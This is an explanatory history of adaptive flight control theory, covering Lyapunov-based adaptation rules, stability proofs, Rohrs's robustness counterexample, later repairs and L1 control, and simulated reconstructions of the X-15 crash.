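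The two rules are just as similar when the controller has two adjustable parameters. In Åström's first-order example, where the controller is *u* = θ₁*r* − θ₂*y*, the MIT rule passes both *r* and *y* through a copy of the model's lag before multiplying each by the error. The Lyapunov rule leaves out these two filters, which makes the controller simpler as well as safer. The energy then falls at a rate set by the model's damping instead of the aircraft's, so the proof holds even if the aircraft is unstable by itself.

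Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the MIT rule used a "partial Lyapunov function". The rule's cost function, *e*²/2, is only the first term of *V*. It does not include the parameter error, where an adaptive loop can store energy and later return it to the output.

A controller that is always stable can still respond badly. Under a constant command, the Lyapunov rule gives

*e*″ + *ae*′ + γ*kr*²*e* = 0,

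which is the equation of a spring whose stiffness grows with the square of the command. With the numbers above and a command of 4, each swing of the error is 7 per cent of the one before. With a command of 40 it is 78 per cent, and the error oscillates twice a second. Lindorff and Carroll describe the same weakness in a higher-order design, whose margin of stability shrank as commands grew even though it could not actually become unstable.

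Phillipson published a remedy in 1968. He added a term β(dθ/d*t*)*r* to the control signal, so that the control responds to how fast the gain is changing as well as to the gain itself. In the first-order example this makes d*V*/d*t* equal to −*ae*² − *k*βγ*r*²*e*², so the damping now increases with the size of the command. The extra term became important again in 1980 for a different reason.

### Does the error go to zero?

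The rate −*ae*² does not depend on θ, so it is zero whenever the output error is zero, however wrong the gain is. *V* can therefore stop falling before it reaches zero. The energy of the weight on the spring also stopped falling at moments, but the spring then set the weight moving again and the energy resumed its fall. A theorem by the American mathematician Joseph LaSalle makes that argument rigorous for systems whose equations do not depend on time.

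Narendra and Valavani (1978), in *A Comparison of Lyapunov and Hyperstability Approaches to Adaptive Control*, explain why LaSalle's theorem does not settle the adaptive case. The pilot's commands enter the error equations and make them change with time, but the theorem covers such changes only if they are periodic. They instead use Barbălat's 1959 lemma that a curve tends to zero if the area under it is finite and it cannot rise or fall arbitrarily fast.

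To apply the lemma, we add up the energy lost, which is the total area under *ae*². This area cannot exceed the starting value of *V*, because *V* never becomes negative. With a finite area, the error could still have ever narrower spikes. But *e* and θ are bounded, so if the command is bounded too, the error equation limits how fast *e* can change. That rules out the spikes, so the error must tend to zero.

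### Does the controller learn the right parameters?

The proof does not show that θ reaches θ*. If the pilot centres the stick, *r* is zero, so the error decays on its own and θ stops changing. When only one gain is unknown, a command that keeps recurring is enough for θ to reach θ*, but several unknown parameters require a more varied command.

In Åström's two-parameter example, the process has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, and the model has a rate of 2 and settles at the commanded value. The correct parameters are θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2, but under a constant command the output settles at the right value for any pair with θ₁ = θ₂ + 2. A controller that stopped at θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 1 would show no error, yet it would respond to the next command at a rate of 1.5 instead of 2.

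A condition called persistent excitation prevents this. Åström's definition amounts to a test on *n* copies of a sampled signal, each delayed by one more sample than the last. The signal is persistently exciting of order *n* if no fixed weighting of these copies makes them cancel out over the long run. A constant signal is only of order 1, because subtracting one copy from the next leaves zero. A sine wave is of order 2, because each sample can be calculated from the two before it. Roughly, each sine wave in the command lets the controller identify two parameters.

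Feedback can reduce the variety further. Suppose the next output is *ay* + *bu*, and the controller always sets *u* = −*Ky*. Increasing *b* by α and *a* by α*K* would then leave the data unchanged, so no amount of flying with a fixed *K* could distinguish the original values from the new ones.

Valavani (1980), in *Stability and Convergence of Adaptive Control Algorithms*, reported that in simulations of all the available algorithms, the parameters almost never reached their true values, even though the output errors went to zero. She did not find this surprising, since the controllers only had to make the output follow the model. A zero error is therefore poor evidence that an adaptive controller's parameters are correct, and the error may return at the pilot's next manoeuvre.

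Estimating the parameters accurately also conflicts with flying smoothly, because it requires commands that nobody would give for any other purpose. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this tension to Feldbaum's work on dual control around 1960. Feldbaum argued that a controller facing an unknown system has to probe it to learn, while being cautious to keep it stable.

### A limit of a quarter cycle

A wrong gain puts a false signal, (θ − θ*)*r*, into the aircraft, and the aircraft's dynamics turn this signal into the output error *e*. The first-order proof relies on *e* rising and falling more or less in step with the false signal, which it doesn't do in most aircraft. The rule multiplies *e* by *r* to decide which way to move θ, so the correction points the right way, on average, if *e* and the false signal are roughly in step.

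The product of two sine waves of the same frequency averages to a positive number if they are less than a quarter of a cycle apart and to a negative number if they are further apart. A stable system is called strictly positive real if it shifts sine waves of every frequency by less than a quarter cycle. The formal definition also limits how closely the shift may approach a quarter cycle at very high frequencies. A first-order lag meets both conditions.

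Parks showed in 1966 how to use this property in a Lyapunov design. For an aircraft with several state variables, the cross term in d*V*/d*t* normally contains the error and its rates of change, so cancelling it requires measuring all of them. Rudolf Kalman proved a lemma that a strictly positive real system has an energy function for which the cross term contains only the output error, so the adaptation rule needs only the output.

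A second-order aircraft, *k*/(*s*² + *a*₁*s* + *a*₂), fails the test because its output lags by more than a quarter cycle at any frequency above the square root of *a*₂, and by nearly half a cycle at high frequencies. Replacing *y*ₘ with *r* in the gradient rule does not help here. In the earlier second-order example, *y*ₘ settled at *r* under a constant command, so the two rules give the same equation and both fail at commands above 3.16.

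Measuring how fast the error is changing would solve the problem. The rule could then use *e* + *ce*′ instead of *e*, where *c* is a positive constant. The rate leads the error by a quarter cycle, so adding it offsets some of the lag. The combination is strictly positive real if *ca*₁ is greater than 1. With *c* = 2 in the example, the Routh–Hurwitz condition becomes 1 + 0.2*r*² > 0.1*r*², which is true for every command.

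Each further stage of lag requires another derivative of the output. The number of stages, called the relative degree, is the number of times one has to differentiate the output before the control signal appears directly. Lindorff and Carroll describe a design by Monopoli and Gilbart that needed one fewer derivative than the relative degree. Differentiating a measurement amplifies its noise, which Valavani gives as the reason for wanting controllers that avoided differentiation. The open problem after Parks was therefore how to adapt to a system of relative degree 2 or more using only its input and output.

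### The augmented error

Monopoli proposed a solution in 1974. It corrects for the MIT rule's assumption that θ is constant. Write *W*[*r*] for the command after it has passed through the known part of the aircraft's dynamics. When θ is changing, *W*[θ*r*] differs from θ*W*[*r*], but the controller knows θ, *r* and *W*, so it can calculate the difference:

ξ = θ*W*[*r*] − *W*[θ*r*].

In a simplified version of the scheme, the controller adds this correction to the error, multiplied by an estimate *k̂* of the unknown strength *k*. The result is the augmented error, ε = *e* + *k̂*ξ. A little algebra shows that

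ε = *k*(θ − θ*)*W*[*r*] + (*k̂* − *k*)ξ.

The signal that corrects the parameter errors no longer lags behind them. The controller now updates θ at the rate −γε*W*[*r*] and *k̂* at the rate −γεξ. If *V* = (*k*/2γ)(θ − θ*)² + (1/2γ)(*k̂* − *k*)², then d*V*/d*t* = −ε². Since *W*[*r*] is proportional to *y*ₘ, the rule for θ is the MIT rule with a corrected error. It is stable on the second-order aircraft for any bounded command and any positive γ.

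With a single unknown gain, the proof is complete because the command is bounded and the aircraft is stable by itself. In general, the controller also has to feed back the aircraft's input and output, so these signals appear in the adaptation rule alongside *r*, and engineers had to prove that they were bounded. Applying Barbălat's lemma to show that the error vanishes requires bounded signals, but the engineers' argument for boundedness already relied on the error vanishing.

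This gap was serious because, in Narendra and Valavani's version of the scheme, correction signals also entered the reference model. The outputs of the aircraft and the model could in principle both grow without bound while the difference between them stayed small. In 1978 Narendra and Valavani could only conjecture that this never happened. Feuer and Morse (1978), in *Adaptive Control of Single-Input, Single-Output Linear Systems*, wrote that Monopoli's stability arguments contained errors and did not support his main claims. They also judged Parks's analysis incomplete and limited to systems of relative degree one. Narendra and Lin, in *Stable Discrete Adaptive Control*, called proving overall stability probably the most important problem to come out of this research.

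### The general proofs

Feuer and Morse presented an adaptive controller that provably kept every signal and gain bounded for a reasonably large class of linear systems, and they believed it was the first to do so. It used no differentiators. Valavani thought it far too complex for practical use, so the search for simpler controllers continued. Åström's list of stability proofs also includes one by Egardt in 1979.

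Three more proofs appeared consecutively in one journal issue in June 1980. *Global stability of parameter-adaptive control systems* (Morse, 1980) proved stability and accurate tracking for two fairly simple algorithms that control one output with one input. *Stable adaptive controller design, part II* (Narendra, Lin and Valavani, 1980) proved the 1978 conjecture for a slightly modified controller. *Discrete-time multivariable adaptive control* (Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, 1980) covered controllers that act at regular intervals, as a digital computer does, and allowed several inputs and outputs.

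Narendra and colleagues added a feedback term of the same form as Phillipson's. In the first-order example, Phillipson's term adds −(*k*β/γ)(dθ/d*t*)² to the rate of change of *V*, which is the same quantity as before written in terms of dθ/d*t*. Since *V* can fall by only a finite amount, the integral of (dθ/d*t*)² over all time must be finite, so the parameters cannot keep changing rapidly forever. A loop with nearly constant parameters behaves much like an ordinary stable loop with a small disturbance, and Narendra and colleagues used this to show that the output stays bounded without assuming it beforehand.

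Goodwin and colleagues had started from methods of fitting parameters to data, such as least squares, rather than from a Lyapunov design. Valavani found that their algorithms also implicitly satisfied the strictly positive real condition. Both approaches led to the same requirement, which suggests that it comes from the adaptive problem itself and not just from one method of proof.

### What the designer still had to know

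All these results concern a linear system whose parameters are unknown but constant. Feuer and Morse state four other assumptions, which became standard for this kind of proof.

The designer has to know the sign of the gain. If *k* is negative, the rule dθ/d*t* = −γ*er* moves θ away from its correct value, and the *V* used in the proof is no longer positive.

The designer also has to know the relative degree exactly to set up the filters that produce the correction signals. The relative degree limits the choice of reference model too, because a controller without differentiators can't make a system respond with fewer stages of lag than the system itself has.

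The third requirement is an upper limit, *n*, on the order of the system. This limit determines how many parameters the controller must adjust. The simpler form of Feuer and Morse's controller adjusts 2*n* + 1 parameters, or nine for a system of up to fourth order.

Finally, the system's zeros must be stable. A zero describes a control signal that produces no output. The controller cancels the zeros to make the output follow the model, which is harmless if these signals die away. But for the system (1 − *s*)/(*s* + 1)², a control signal that satisfies d*u*/d*t* = *u* grows 2.7-fold every second with no lasting effect on the output. The control surfaces could therefore reach their limits while the tracking error was zero. Aircraft can have unstable zeros like this one. When a pilot pulls up, the tail first pushes the aircraft down, so it initially loses height.

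Feuer and Morse did not know whether weaker assumptions would be enough, such as bounds on the relative degree instead of its exact value. Their proofs and those of 1980 also left out noise. Valavani knew of no global proof for systems with random disturbances, and of very few rigorous results for systems whose parameters changed with time, as an aircraft's do when it re-enters the atmosphere. The theory of 1980 therefore covered an aircraft with unknown characteristics in steady conditions, but not the rapid change in dynamic pressure that Honeywell had built the MH-96 to handle.

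### Did the crash lead to the theory?

Lyapunov designs for adaptive control began before the X-15 crash. Lindorff and Carroll credit early efforts by E. R. Rang, by Butchart and Shackcloth, and by Parks. Rang's internal Honeywell memorandum on deriving adaptive controllers from stability considerations dates from May 1962, five months after the MH-96 first flew. Butchart and Shackcloth's paper followed in 1965 and Parks's in July 1966. In February 1967, nine months before the crash, *Design of model reference control systems using a Lyapunov synthesis technique* (Shackcloth, 1967) extended the method so that a controller could adjust every parameter of a high-order system.

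Honeywell could not have used any of this when it designed the MH-96 in 1959 and 1960. The general proofs of June 1980 came twelve and a half years after the crash.

There is little evidence that the crash prompted the later work. Lindorff and Carroll's 1972 survey, which NASA funded, never mentions the X-15. Feuer and Morse, writing with Air Force funding, cite the general difficulty of controlling processes whose characteristics vary widely. Åström's (1996) *Adaptive control around 1960* lists the motives for the field's early growth as advances in control theory, demanding uses in flight and industry, and an interest in learning and in decisions under uncertainty.

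Two later accounts could suggest a connection between the crash and the theory that followed, but neither states one. Åström's lecture places the crash at the end of the "brave era" and the emergence of theory immediately after it. Dydek and colleagues write that "sobering lessons" about the trade-off between stability and performance turned the field towards provably stable designs. They do not say that those lessons came from the crash, even though their paper is about the X-15.

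The crash may still have made engineers and sponsors more cautious about flying adaptive controllers, even if that caution does not show up in published papers. But the crash gave theorists little to work on, because the 1968 accident board had not analysed the MH-96 in detail. They solved the mathematical problem that Whitaker's group had left open in 1958.

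## Why did proven adaptive controllers still fail?

The general proofs of 1980 assumed there were no disturbances and required the designer to know the system's relative degree exactly. No real aircraft meets those conditions. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, published by a group at MIT that September, showed how much this mattered. Charles Rohrs had just written his doctoral thesis on the subject, and Lena Valavani had co-authored one of the 1980 proofs. The full account appeared in a journal as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

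### The counterexample

The designer in their example believes that the plant is 2/(*s* + 1), a first-order lag with a time constant of one second. The reference model is 3/(*s* + 3), which responds three times as fast. The controller is *u* = θ₁*r* − θ₂*y*, and it adapts by the Lyapunov rule with an adaptation gain of 1:

dθ₁/d*t* = −*er*, dθ₂/d*t* = *ey*.

If the plant matched the designer's model, the correct values would be θ₁ = 1.5 and θ₂ = 1, and the proof would guarantee stability.

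The true plant also contains the term 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229), which behaves roughly like two more lags of 1/15 second each. This term passes steady signals unchanged and slow ones almost unchanged, so tests with slow commands would hardly reveal it.

At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the one-second lag delays a signal by 86 degrees and the extra part delays it by another 94. The total is 180 degrees, so the output moves in exactly the opposite direction to the input. The plant also shrinks the signal to about a seventeenth of its size at this frequency, so a feedback gain of 17 restores it to full size and sustains the oscillation. The Routh–Hurwitz test gives the same limit. With θ₂ constant, the loop's equation is

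*s*³ + 31*s*² + 259*s* + 229 + 458θ₂ = 0,

which is stable if 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458θ₂, or θ₂ < 17.03.

The gain of a fixed controller with θ₂ = 1 could therefore be raised seventeenfold before the omitted lags made the system unstable. The lags are dangerous with the adaptive controller because it adjusts θ₂ itself and can raise it past that limit.

### A fast command

In the first simulation, the parameters started at θ₁ = 1.14 and θ₂ = 0.65, values at which the loop would be stable if they were held fixed. The command was 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t*. The plant reverses signals at this frequency, so the output opposed the command. The rule raised θ₁, as it would for an aircraft that was reacting too weakly. A larger θ₁ made the reversed output larger, which increased the error and raised θ₁ further. The averaging method gives an initial rise in θ₁ of about 0.18 per second.

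The parameters and the oscillation grew steadily, and then the whole system became violently unstable within a 20-second run, while the parameters were still well inside the range where a loop with fixed parameters is stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in an MIT report with the same title as the journal paper, observed no instability with a slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second, where the initial loop lags by only 133 degrees.

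They explained the difference by how the adaptation path works. It multiplies the error by a signal, accumulates the product in the parameter, and multiplies the parameter by the signal again. If the error and the signal contain the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part, which the parameter accumulates for as long as it lasts. The path therefore has infinite gain, meaning that the ratio of its output to its input has no upper limit.

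The Lyapunov proof holds even with infinite gain, as long as the rest of the loop meets the quarter-cycle condition. The extra lags violate that condition at high frequencies.

### A disturbance that persists

A disturbance can destabilize the same controller without any fast command. The simplest case has no command at all and a constant disturbance of 3 added to the measured output. The model's output is then zero, so the error equals the measured output, which settles at 3/(1 + 2θ₂). The rule for θ₂ becomes

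dθ₂/d*t* = *e*² = 9/(1 + 2θ₂)².

The right-hand side is always positive, so θ₂ can only rise, which is called parameter drift. Starting from 0.65, θ₂ takes about 800 seconds to reach 17.03. The error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.1 over that time, so the controller appears to improve until it goes unstable. In their simulation, Rohrs and colleagues also saw the output settle for a long time with a nonzero error while the feedback gain grew until the loop failed.

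A smaller disturbance delays the failure but does not prevent it. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours to cause instability, so a flight test lasting an hour or two would not reveal the problem.

Oscillating disturbances cause the same problem. With a steady command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8*t*, the output again seemed to settle while θ₂ drifted away. None of the systems analysed with constant commands could counter the drift at any disturbance frequency. At 16.1 radians per second, a disturbance of the same size set off the faster instability that the command had caused.

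Designers can keep fast signals out of the command, but not out of the disturbances. Filtering the plant's output left the basic problem unchanged, and filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which the loop went unstable.

### What the counterexample refuted

The theorems were valid, but they guarantee that all signals stay bounded only if the plant meets certain conditions. The designer in the example assumes a plant of order one and relative degree one, but the real plant has order three and relative degree three, and the second route to instability adds a disturbance. The theorems therefore do not apply to this plant, and its instability does not contradict them. The X-15's filter error was a similar omission, since its designers had left out how the servo behaved at its rate limit.

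Assuming a higher-order model would not solve the problem in general. Rohrs and colleagues argued that every physical system has unmodelled dynamics at high enough frequencies and that trying to model them all is futile. A proof that requires the exact relative degree therefore depends on information that no designer has.

It was less clear how far this discredited adaptive control, and the group later softened its verdict. In April 1983, it wrote that the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. The 1985 version allowed the algorithms to be used where a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net" could guarantee stability. The 1983 report also thanks two colleagues for finding errors in the original simulations, which the group had since corrected.

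### Åström's reply

In a commentary printed after the 1985 paper, Åström blamed poor excitation and said he thought that infinite gain did not capture every aspect of the problem. A constant command does not determine both parameters. In Rohrs's example, it gives zero error for every pair with θ₁ = θ₂ + 0.5. The pair (1.5, 1) is safe and the pair (17.5, 17) is on the verge of instability, but both give the same steady output. A disturbance can therefore push the parameters along this line without the controller correcting them.

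A sinusoidal command determines both parameters, so the line shrinks to a point. Åström noted that the point's position depends on the command's frequency. For Rohrs's plant, we can calculate that position by requiring the true plant and the model to respond identically at that frequency.

| Command frequency (radians per second) | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₂ as a share of the critical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.26 | 7% |
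| 5 | 1.53 | 2.72 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 7.31 | 43% |
| 16.1 | 0 | 17.03 | 100% |

A slow command therefore leads the controller to safe parameters, while a command at 16.1 radians per second leads it to the critical gain. Åström proposed ensuring that the command contained enough slow variation to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise. If it lacked this variation, the controller could add small test signals or stop adapting. He compared this to the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

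Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They pointed out that the commands destabilizing their controller already met the usual definition of sufficient excitation, so the excitation must also be slow and strong. Even then, the controller might tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. The two explanations fit together, since poor excitation lets the parameters drift and the omitted lags make that drift dangerous.

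### Bursting

Drift does not always cause permanent instability. Once the gain passes its critical value, the growing oscillation can excite the system enough to drive the parameters back to safe values. The output then settles, the excitation disappears, and the drift begins again. Engineers call this cycle bursting. An adaptive controller can run smoothly for hours, oscillate violently for a short time, and then run smoothly again with no change in the plant.

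Brian Anderson, who had helped analyse the MIT rule in the 1980s, reviewed the field's mistakes in Anderson (2005), *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*. His list includes bursting, the MIT rule and Rohrs's counterexample, which he describes as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms. He thought that practitioners who distrusted adaptive control had good reason to, because several methods had flaws that were not obvious at first and usually showed up as unexpected instability. He believed that explaining the failures and finding remedies would restore confidence.

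Anderson also notes that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. With Rohrs's plant, for example, the designer's model predicts a loop that responds at 3 radians per second when θ₂ = 1, where the extra lags matter little. At θ₂ = 17 it predicts 35 radians per second, far beyond the point where the lags dominate. The controller can thus adjust itself out of the range in which its model is accurate.

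### The repairs and their costs

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the repairs of the 1980s into two groups. Some engineers kept the adaptation rule but required persistently exciting commands, while others modified the rule. The table below applies the modifications to the example with no command and a constant disturbance of 3, using illustrative constants.

| Repair | d*θ*₂/d*t* | Where θ₂ stops |
|---|---|---|
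| None | *e*² | Never |
| Dead zone | *e*² while *e* is above 0.5, then 0 | 2.5 |
| Projection | *e*², with θ₂ limited to 5 | 5 |
| σ-modification | *e*² − 0.1θ₂ | 2.5 |
| *e*-modification | *e*² − 0.2*e*θ₂ | 2.5 |
| Normalization | *e*²/(1 + *e*²) | Never |

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be due to disturbances, so the designer has to know how large the disturbances are. If the zone in the example were 0.05 wide instead of 0.5, θ₂ would pass 17 before the error entered the zone. If the zone is too wide, the controller leaves errors that it could have corrected. Even without a disturbance, the error may remain anywhere inside the zone.

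Projection keeps each parameter within fixed limits and leaves the adaptation rule unchanged inside them, so the controller can still reach the correct values. But the designer must choose limits that include the correct values and exclude the dangerous ones, which requires some knowledge of the omitted dynamics. When the effectiveness of the controls varies widely, one set of limits may not be enough. The MH-96 also had an upper limit on its gain, but that limit suited thin air and gave no protection in dense air.

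The σ-modification adds a leak that constantly pulls the parameter towards zero. It needs no estimate of the disturbance, but the leak also acts when there is no disturbance. In quiet flight, θ₂ would decay with a time constant of 10 seconds and lose its adapted value. If the aircraft were unstable without feedback, its output would then grow until the error pushed θ₂ back up, so the σ-modification can itself cause bursts.

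The *e*-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so the leak stops when the error is zero. While any error remains, the leak still pulls the parameter away from its correct value, so the proof that the error goes to zero in the ideal case no longer works in general.

Normalization, which had already made the MIT rule less sensitive to large commands, also helps with omitted dynamics. The effect of these dynamics grows with the signals, and dividing by the size of the signals makes it more like a bounded disturbance. Normalization also slows adaptation when the signals are large. It does not stop drift by itself, so engineers combine it with one of the other repairs. In the example, it delays the instability by only 16 seconds out of 800.

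Persistent excitation does not change the rule, but it requires the aircraft to keep manoeuvring, slowly and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbances. In steady flight, the controller would have to add these manoeuvres itself.

The repairs also weakened the theoretical guarantees. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that these are no longer global after accounting for unmodelled dynamics and limits on the control signal. They hold only for some starting conditions or some sizes of signal.

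### A later proof that covers Rohrs's plant

Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues later proved a global result for Rohrs's plant. Their 2013 paper, *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, shows that a controller with projection keeps all signals bounded for any bounded command. They set the limit on θ₂ at 16.7, just below the critical value of 17.03.

Their proof allows the error to grow at times. If the error becomes large, the rule drives θ₂ to its upper limit within a finite time. At that limit, the loop behaves almost like a fixed linear loop, which is stable because 16.7 is below the critical gain, so the error cannot keep growing. With Rohrs's original command, θ₂ drifted for 1,377.5 seconds before it reached the region next to the limit and stayed there. When they removed the limit, the system became unstable.

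The controller adapts only θ₂. It fixes θ₁ at 1.5, which requires the designer to know the strength of the plant, and it limits θ₂ to 16.7, which requires knowing the omitted lags. Rohrs's controller was designed without either piece of information. Bounded behaviour can also be poor. With a constant command of 10, θ₂ cycled endlessly in and out of the region near its limit.

The guaranteed bound is also far too loose to be useful in practice. With the constants that Hussain and colleagues give for this plant, their formula allows the state to reach at least 20 million times the largest command. Their simulations performed much better, with an error below 1 in one case where the command peaked at 2.3, but the proof does not guarantee errors that small.

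Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues had used a similar argument in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear plants where the controller can measure every state. An MIT thesis on the same problem, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, observed that practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems had been an open problem since the early 1980s.

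### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

The repairs described so far all limit how fast or how far the controller adapts. L1 adaptive control, which Cao and Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, instead lets the controller estimate the unknown effects as fast as the computer allows. A low-pass filter then passes only the slow part of the resulting correction to the control surfaces.

Supporters of L1 control say that it separates the speed of adaptation from robustness. In *L1 Adaptive Controller*, Banerjee (2019) also lists a guaranteed tolerance for time delay and guaranteed behaviour while the controller is still adapting, without any need for persistent excitation. The original form of L1 control rests on five assumptions, including that the unmodelled dynamics are stable and that the system's zeros are stable. The modified version that Banerjee analyses drops the assumption about the zeros.

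The main criticism of L1 control is that it is hardly adaptive. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) proves that, for the systems it considers and for any adaptation gain, the controller's output equals that of a PI controller plus a term that goes to zero. A PI controller responds to the present error and the accumulated error with fixed gains.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the plant is d*y*/d*t* = −*my* + *u* + *d*, where *m* is the desired rate and *d* stands for everything unknown. The command is zero. Infinitely fast adaptation would estimate *d* perfectly as d*y*/d*t* + *my* − *u*. The controller passes this estimate through a filter of bandwidth ω and subtracts it:

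d*u*/d*t* = −ω*u* − ω(d*y*/d*t* + *my* − *u*) = −ω(d*y*/d*t* + *my*).

The terms in *u* cancel. Integrating what remains gives *u* = −ω*y* − ω*m*∫*y* d*t*, which is a PI controller with fixed gains ω and ω*m*.

Other critics argued in 2014 that the filter in L1 control reduces robustness to unmodelled dynamics, and that very fast adaptation produces equations that a flight computer may fail to solve accurately. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) defends the method, arguing that these critics misunderstood where the filter acts and that L1 control limits the error in the control signal in a way standard adaptive controllers cannot. It accepts that fast adaptation can cause numerical problems, but says the filter weakens the resulting oscillations.

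The filter allows fast estimation without sending fast commands to the control surfaces, but the designer still has to choose its bandwidth. Applied to Rohrs's plant, the limiting PI controller is stable only if the filter's bandwidth is below about 22 radians per second, a figure that depends on the lags the designer left out of the model. The designer therefore still trades performance against robustness, but through the filter instead of the adaptation gain. *A fuzzy logic feedback filter design tuned with PSO* (2018), which favours L1 control, even proposes adjusting the filter during operation to get more robustness along with fast adaptation.

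### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) cites Rohrs's example in studying controllers that learn with an inaccurate model. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) develops deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, a descendant of the dead zone. "Matched" means that the omitted dynamics act on the plant at the same point as the control signal, where the controller can oppose them directly.

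*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the theory to nonlinear plants with random noise, which the 1980 proofs did not cover. Its theorem guarantees stability as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold that depends on the model, the noise and the system's initial history.

The theorem also applies when the model is a neural network, with the difference between the network and the real plant counted as unmodelled dynamics. A larger network may fit the plant better, leaving less unmodelled, but its output may also change more sharply when its input changes slightly, which lowers the threshold. A more accurate model can therefore leave the controller with less protection against the errors that remain.

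## How have adaptive controllers with stability proofs done in simulation and flight?

Adaptive controllers with stability proofs have done well in simulations and on test aircraft, in one case despite a fault that left a human pilot barely in control. But the proofs generally applied to mathematical models simpler than the aircraft that flew, so test teams also relied on safety pilots, limits and conventional controllers. The X-15 is a good example of this gap because engineers from MIT and Boeing simulated what a modern controller would have done on the 1967 flight that crashed.

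### Flying the X-15 again in a computer

In their 2008 study, Dydek and colleagues modelled the X-15's motion in all six degrees of freedom, taking the aircraft's aerodynamic properties from flight measurements, wind tunnels and theory. An automatic control loop replaced the pilot, adjusting thrust and pitch to follow the speed and altitude of a typical high-altitude mission. When they simulated no fault, their reconstruction of the MH-96 generally kept the altitude error below 1 per cent of the peak altitude and the speed error below 3 per cent of the top speed.

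In the next simulation, the right half of the tail lost 80 per cent of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The nose drifted off its heading and hovered around 15 degrees away between 120 and 200 seconds, much as it had paused at 15 degrees on the real flight. Near the peak, the simulated aircraft left its planned path and went into a rolling dive. With the same fault, a new Lyapunov-based controller completed the flight about as accurately as it had without the fault.

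The new controller combines a conventional linear-quadratic (LQ) baseline layer with an adaptive layer. The baseline gains minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control movements. The engineers calculated these gains for ten operating points along the planned path, and the controller schedules them in flight. The adaptive layer adds a correction, which is a weighted sum of the same measurements plus a constant. A Lyapunov rule adjusts the weights, and a leak pulls them back only if they exceed a set size.

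### Learning when a surface is at its limit

An adaptive controller can adapt wrongly when a control surface reaches its limit. After the simulated fault, the right half of the tail at its full 30 degrees had only as much effect as 6 degrees normally would. If the aircraft needed more than that, it would fall behind the reference model. A simple adaptation rule would then raise the gain, but the surface could not move any further, so the error would remain and the gain would keep rising.

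The new controller calculates how much of the error comes from the missing deflection and adapts only to the rest. The first-order example used earlier for the Lyapunov rule shows how this can work. The controller requests a deflection θ*r*, the surface delivers *u*, and the difference is Δ = *u* − θ*r*. The error equation gains one term:

d*e*/d*t* = −*ae* + *k*(θ − θ*)*r* + *k*Δ.

The controller runs a second equation that predicts the error due to Δ, using an estimate *k̂* of the unknown strength:

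d*e*_Δ/d*t* = −*ae*_Δ + *k̂*Δ.

It then adapts to ε = *e* − *e*_Δ, changing θ at the rate −γε*r* and *k̂* at the rate γεΔ. The function *V* = ε²/2 + (*k*/2γ)(θ − θ*)² + (1/2γ)(*k̂* − *k*)² changes at the rate −*a*ε², so ε and both parameters stay bounded.

The actual error also contains *e*_Δ, which stays bounded only if the aircraft is stable without control. In the unstable system d*y*/d*t* = *y* + *u*, with *u* limited to ±1, even full opposite control cannot stop *y* from growing once it exceeds 1. Lavretsky and Hovakimyan's *Positive µ-modification for Stable Adaptation in the Presence of Input Constraints*, which covers a related design, therefore proves global tracking only for systems that are stable without control. For unstable systems, it estimates the region of starting conditions from which the controller can recover.

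### Would all 200 flights have been safe?

The simulation by Dydek and colleagues does not support their broad claim that all 200 X-15 flights, "without a single exception", would have been safe with a modern controller.

The first difficulty is that Dydek and colleagues assumed the fault, in which half the tail lost most of its effect. They suggested that the electrical disturbance could have caused a sudden loss of control effectiveness. But on the real flight the disturbance lowered the gains and kept the control rockets off, and none of the investigations described earlier reports such a loss. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the events from the radio transcript in Jenkins's history and wrote that recorded data from the crash was not available, although Thompson and Welsh had published the recorded pitch gain.

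The simulated aircraft had four controls: thrust, the two halves of the tail and the rudder. It had no control rockets, so the simulation could not reproduce the failure that let the nose drift in near-vacuum.

The simulation also could not produce the final oscillation, which Orr later traced to the filters and rate saturation, because it modelled neither. The simulated MH-96 had no filter against structural vibration, and Dydek's thesis represents its amplifier and servo as a simple gain. The simulated actuators had a position limit of 30 degrees but no rate limit. If commanded to swing 15 degrees either way once a second, they would lag by about 1 degree of phase, compared with 64 degrees for a surface limited to 26 degrees per second.

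The simulation showed a limit cycle, but at a different stage of the accident. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, while on the real flight the oscillation began seven seconds after Adams had recovered. Dydek's thesis shows the simulated limit cycle between 250 and 275 seconds. According to the 2008 paper, the model probably loses accuracy soon after the dive begins, between 250 and 300 seconds.

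The comparison was also uneven. The MH-96 fed back only the three rotation rates, while the new controller also used angle of attack and sideslip. On the real X-15, these came from a nose sensor that was unreliable above 250,000 feet, but the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The new baseline layer also needed accurate aerodynamic data and a gain schedule, which the Air Force had hoped to avoid by using adaptive control. The engineers designed it with the same aircraft model they used to test it.

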